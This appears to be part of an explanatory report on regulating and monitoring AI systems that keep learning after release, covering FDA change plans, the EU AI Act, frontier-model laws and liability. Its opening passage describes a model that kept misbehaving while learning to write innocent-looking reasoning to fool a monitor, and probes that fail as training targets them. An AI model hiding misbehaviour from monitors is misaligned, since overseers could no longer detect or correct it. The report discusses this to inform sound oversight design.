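A monitor can stop working if the system learns from it. Barez and Chan both warn that a system given the same tests repeatedly may learn to pass them without becoming safer. This can happen by accident if the vendor's training process treats test conversations as ordinary use.

Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever another model found signs of misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but learned to write innocent-looking reasoning. Probes have a similar weakness. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probe scores to train a model and notes that an unchanged probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. Its remedy is to keep updating the probe on the model's current activations.

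The sandbox procedure of Pacchiardi and colleagues switches learning off during tests, so the system cannot learn from them directly. A vendor can get the same result in deployment by testing a temporary copy and then deleting it, along with its notes and logs. Tests can still shape the system indirectly, because if the vendor discards every version that triggers an alarm, the remaining versions are the ones that pass, whether or not they are safe. The vendor should therefore keep some tests and probes out of both training and everyday decisions, and use them only for occasional audits.

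### The cost of testing every copy

Watching for drift becomes much harder when each user has a separate copy that learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every copy after every change. If a million users each sent their own coding assistant 20 requests a day, testing each copy on 500 prompts a day would require 500 million answers, 25 times as many as the users request. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having a model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day.

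The vendor could test a random sample instead. Testing 1,000 copies a day would increase the number of answers by only 2.5%. If one copy in 1,000 had become dangerous, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one dangerous copy. If an attacker had corrupted only ten copies, the chance would be about 1%. Random sampling can therefore reveal a widespread problem, but it offers little protection when an attacker targets only a few users.

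Signals that are easy to collect, such as an unusual probe reading, a burst of new notes or a sudden change in refusals, can help the vendor choose which copies to test. The amount of testing needed also depends on what differs between the copies. If they share the same weights and differ only in their notes, the vendor can test the weights once and concentrate on what the notes change. If each copy has its own weights, a test result for one is much weaker evidence about the others, and the vendor may need to recalibrate the probes for each copy.

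## Regulatory approval for products that keep changing

The maker of a medical scanner or a hiring tool has to satisfy official rules as well as run its own tests. Those rules usually apply to one version of the product. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that a certificate may therefore no longer match a system that learns in use.

A regulator could demand a new application for every change. A product with a five-hour release cycle, like Cursor's Composer, would then need about 1,750 approvals a year. The regulator could instead forbid learning after approval. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report a preliminary consensus for such a ban in international talks on vehicle safety in 2021. A compromise is to approve a range of future changes in advance, along with the method for testing them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA),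 which regulates medical devices, has developed this approach in the most detail.

### Change plans for medical devices

A predetermined change control plan lists the changes a manufacturer intends to make to a device after it goes on sale. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. The agency proposed such plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes a plan with three parts. The December 2024 edition explains what each part should contain.

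1. The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It states how often the device will change, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether all devices will get the same ones. The device must keep its intended use.
2. The modification protocol covers data collection, retraining, testing and release. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so a series of small losses should show up. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the change.
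3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of all of them together.

The FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor the device after updates, and suggests that they consider criteria for a rollback.

The manufacturer generally cannot change the plan without a new submission. In this way, the plan resembles a permission gate whose limits the learner cannot widen. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize or ask a court to stop. However, the guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can propose another approach that meets the law.

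### Two changes to one device

One of the FDA's invented examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to raise the program's sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes it catches, to a stated level. It also allows the program to accept images from more X-ray machines. The manufacturer retrains the program on new data, following the protocol. The program reaches the sensitivity target, and its performance on the new machines is statistically equivalent to that on the old ones, so the manufacturer updates the label and releases the new version without a new submission.

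The manufacturer then uses the same image database to train the program to recognise pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung and can make it collapse. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but it needs a new submission because the plan did not include it and the FDA has not assessed what happens to patients when the program misses a collapsed lung.

A system can also acquire a skill that nobody planned. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains a program that detects when intensive-care patients become unstable, and finds that the program can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must file a new submission before adding prediction to the device's approved uses. A general-purpose learner would routinely acquire unplanned skills like this.

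*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under such a plan. Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these are missing, the system uses version 1 instead.

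The researchers, some of whom work for Fibresolve's maker, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the program correctly cleared, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. That is three more correct diagnoses among the 83 patients with the disease and three fewer false alarms among the other 217. The difference in sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the test did not show that version 2 is better. It only had to rule out a loss of 10 points or more, which it did easily.

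A 10-point margin is wide for a program that catches 41% of cases, because losing 10 points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it now finds. Several permitted losses in a row could make the program much worse. The protocol limits this by requiring the updated device to meet the original device's minimums, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but if the maker kept using this group, later versions could come to fit it by luck. The cases also come from registries and trials that collected patients between 2005 and 2018, so testing on them can't show whether the program still works well for today's patients and scanners.

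### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked for them among AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 43 plans among 794 devices, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Only 72% of the plans reported all the elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible "missed opportunity" and could not identify why so few manufacturers use the plans.

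A device can have a plan for changes without learning by itself. The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. But Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt. *AEGIS* (2026) still describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation. Neither account mentions a device that learns automatically in use. Fibresolve's engineers built version 2, tested it and locked the algorithm again, so the plan sped up an ordinary release.

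### The EU's rules on continued learning

The EU's AI Act directly addresses systems that keep learning after deployment. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or grade exams. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements.

Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a hiring tool ranks graduates of one college too low. Employers then rarely interview them, so the tool receives few examples that could correct its mistake, and the next update may rank them lower still. The provider could reduce the risk by having employers interview some applicants at random. The Act does not state how much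 bias may remain.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes to it and its performance don't count as a substantial modification under Article 43(4) if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

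*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed that description must be. If the hiring tool's provider only had to promise that accuracy would stay above 90%, the exception would cover almost anything the tool might learn. But if the provider had to list each change, the exception would cover very little, because learning in use is meant to respond to things the provider did not foresee. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, writing about the 2021 draft of Article 43(4), thought that predicting the changes might be "virtually impossible" in some settings.

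Medical devices in the EU also fall under a separate law. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, updates can trigger a new assessment under either law, and the cost often leads manufacturers to sell static models. The reform would add change plans to the medical device law, but again only for changes manufacturers can anticipate.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider therefore has a reason to start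 selling a system before that date and then avoid changing its design significantly.

### Frontier models after release

The laws below cover the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. They mostly require developers to assess risks, publish what they do and report accidents, and they don't require a regulator's approval for each model.

The EU's code of practice of July 2025 offers developers a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs it sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. It must update the report if its reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold, for instance because further training, new tools or more computing power have made the model more capable. If the company makes such a change on purpose, it must finish reassessing the risks before releasing the change. It must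 also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for models that have not changed.

California's SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must explain how they decide what counts as substantial, which leaves the threshold to them. A company that updates its model in small daily steps could set a threshold that no single step reaches. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's approach closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers there will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

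Developers' own safety frameworks contain similar triggers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers significant changes in how the company deploys a model and small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for another assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Both frameworks rely on the developer noticing such gains, which requires some testing of every update.

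For a time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also called for a full assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Version 3, from February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months. A fixed schedule suits a system that keeps learning better because it applies even if no single update is large. But a product that updates every five hours would go through almost 900 updates in six months, so the developer would still need to test it between scheduled reviews.

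### Gains made outside the model

Rules about models can also miss improvements that leave the model unchanged. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, make this case in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. Many current rules assume that a model's abilities depend mainly on the data and computing power used to train it, so that a developer can find the dangerous ones before release. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways in which users can add abilities later:

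- Inference gain comes from more computing power while the model works on a task. With one such method, a small open model with 4 billion parameters matched the larger reasoning model o3-mini.
- Systems gain comes from tools, instructions and software around the model. Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw.
- Asset gain comes from something the developer never had, such as a government's classified data on weapons.

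They expect lifelong learning to widen the gap, since poisoned data or lost safety training can make a model unsafe after release. They suggest monitoring after deployment, but add that much depends on how companies implement lifelong learning.

Experiments described earlier support the general argument, since agents gained skills and refused fewer requests with no change to their weights. If the coding assistant changed in this way through its notes, the underlying model would not change, and California's trigger for a "substantially modified" model might never apply. The EU code also covers new tools and changes in how companies build the model into other systems.

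Goemans and colleagues would keep the rules for models and add others. Companies that build much more capable systems on top of a model could test those systems themselves. Regulators could look at how a whole company manages risk, and cloud providers could watch for unusual patterns of use. Goemans and colleagues also want developers to test what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than what the model can do.

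One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and other impressive systems used frontier or near-frontier models, so controlling those models remains the most effective step. Goemans and colleagues accept that such control matters, but reply that as widely available models improve, more people can get dangerous results even if the best results still require a frontier model. Critics can also argue that the alternatives are premature, because there are far too many downstream companies to supervise closely, and monitoring cloud customers raises legal and privacy problems that Goemans and colleagues concede are unsolved. Several of these proposals would also move some responsibility from model developers, where many of the paper's contributors work, to other companies. But when a system learns through its notes, the company that runs it may be the only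 one able to see what has changed.

### Whether approved systems should stay frozen

The case for freezing is that a regulator can test a fixed system thoroughly, record how it fails, and know that the same system will be running next year. Poisoned notes cannot accumulate in it, and its refusals cannot weaken over time. Anyone who wants to change it has to bring the regulator new evidence.

Behdin and colleagues reply that the world changes even if the system does not. They describe four kinds of change:

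1. The system's own actions alter its surroundings. When Lyft's program sends a driver across town, it changes which drivers are available for the next riders.
2. Conditions change for other reasons, such as the seasons or worn machinery.
3. People change what they want from the system, or legislators change the rules.
4. Situations arise that did not occur in training, including rare disasters.

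They illustrate the second kind with a simulated pendulum that a program has to swing upright and balance. As rust builds up in the joint, the program needs more force. One version kept learning for 250,000 steps. The researchers saved a copy every 30,000 steps and ran each copy without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later frozen copies did as well as the learner. On the rusting one, the frozen copies got worse while the learner stayed close to its best performance, and the pattern held across 30 runs.

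Frozen medical software can also deteriorate as patients and clinical practice change. *AEGIS* adds that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual decline, which is not a reportable event. An approved device could therefore get worse for years without triggering an official warning.

This is a good argument against freezing a system forever, but a weaker one for letting it update without review. The pendulum experiment measured performance on one task with a reliable reward. It involved no attacker, no refusals that learning could erode and no users whose approval could mislead the learner. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems that receive a trustworthy measure of success after release, and acknowledge that a failing sensor could corrupt what the system learns. Lyft's team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and the company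 ran extensive experiments, switching between the old and new programs, before it released the learning version everywhere.

Periodic retraining under a change plan lies between the two positions. Behdin and colleagues object that performance then falls between updates, and that people have to decide when and how to retrain. How much the decline matters depends on how fast the world changes. If a scanner's accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points a month and its maker updates it once a year, it is never more than 2.4 points below its best. A fraud detector that loses one point a week would be 26 points down after six months. A yearly review is probably acceptable for the scanner, but the fraud detector needs frequent updates, which require automatic tests and a reliable fallback.

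The severity of errors also matters. A mistaken match between a driver and a rider wastes a few minutes and Lyft can correct it with the next update, but a wrong diagnosis may cause irreversible harm. For products that can injure people, it seems reasonable to keep the approved version fixed, monitor it for drift and allow tested updates under a plan. In-Cell Learning, which confines weight changes so that the released file stays the same, would still require those tests.

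### Liability when copies diverge

Approved products can still cause accidents, and people who are injured may seek compensation. Fernández Llorca and colleagues distinguish three legal routes. Under fault-based liability, the victim has to prove that someone caused the harm negligently or on purpose. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the harm resulted from a risk for which someone is responsible. Under product liability, the victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Traditionally, the defect must have existed when the product went on sale.

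Learning makes that last point very hard to prove. Suppose a company sells a thousand identical delivery robots. One spends a year in a crowded market, learns to push through small gaps between people, and breaks someone's ankle. The manufacturer can show that the robot was safe when it left the factory and that the other 999 still are. Testing a different copy would tell an expert little about this one, and the robot may have changed again since the accident. The victim would need the robot's weights and memory from the day of the accident, and a record of how it learned the habit.

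The manufacturer may also argue that it could not have foreseen the habit. Many legal systems allow a "development risk" defence, under which a producer is not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available at the time of sale. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite a European Commission expert group that recommended against allowing this defence for such products. If it were allowed, a company could strengthen its defence by making its product less predictable.

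The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, removes some of these obstacles. It covers software, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. If learning substantially modifies a product, the law treats the modified version as newly placed on the market, so a manufacturer cannot always rely on the robot's condition when it left the factory. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true, but the company may rebut the presumption. The development risk defence is still generally available, but countries can restrict it.

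The directive does not fully settle who pays when a customer helped to shape the copy. If the robot's operator rewarded fast deliveries and ignored complaints from pedestrians, the manufacturer could blame the operator's feedback, and the operator could blame a design that learned from it. Saved versions and logs for each copy would help a court decide who is responsible. The directive covers only claims by people, not companies. If the coding assistant learns a bad habit at a company and deletes the company's database, the company's claim will depend mainly on its contract with the vendor.
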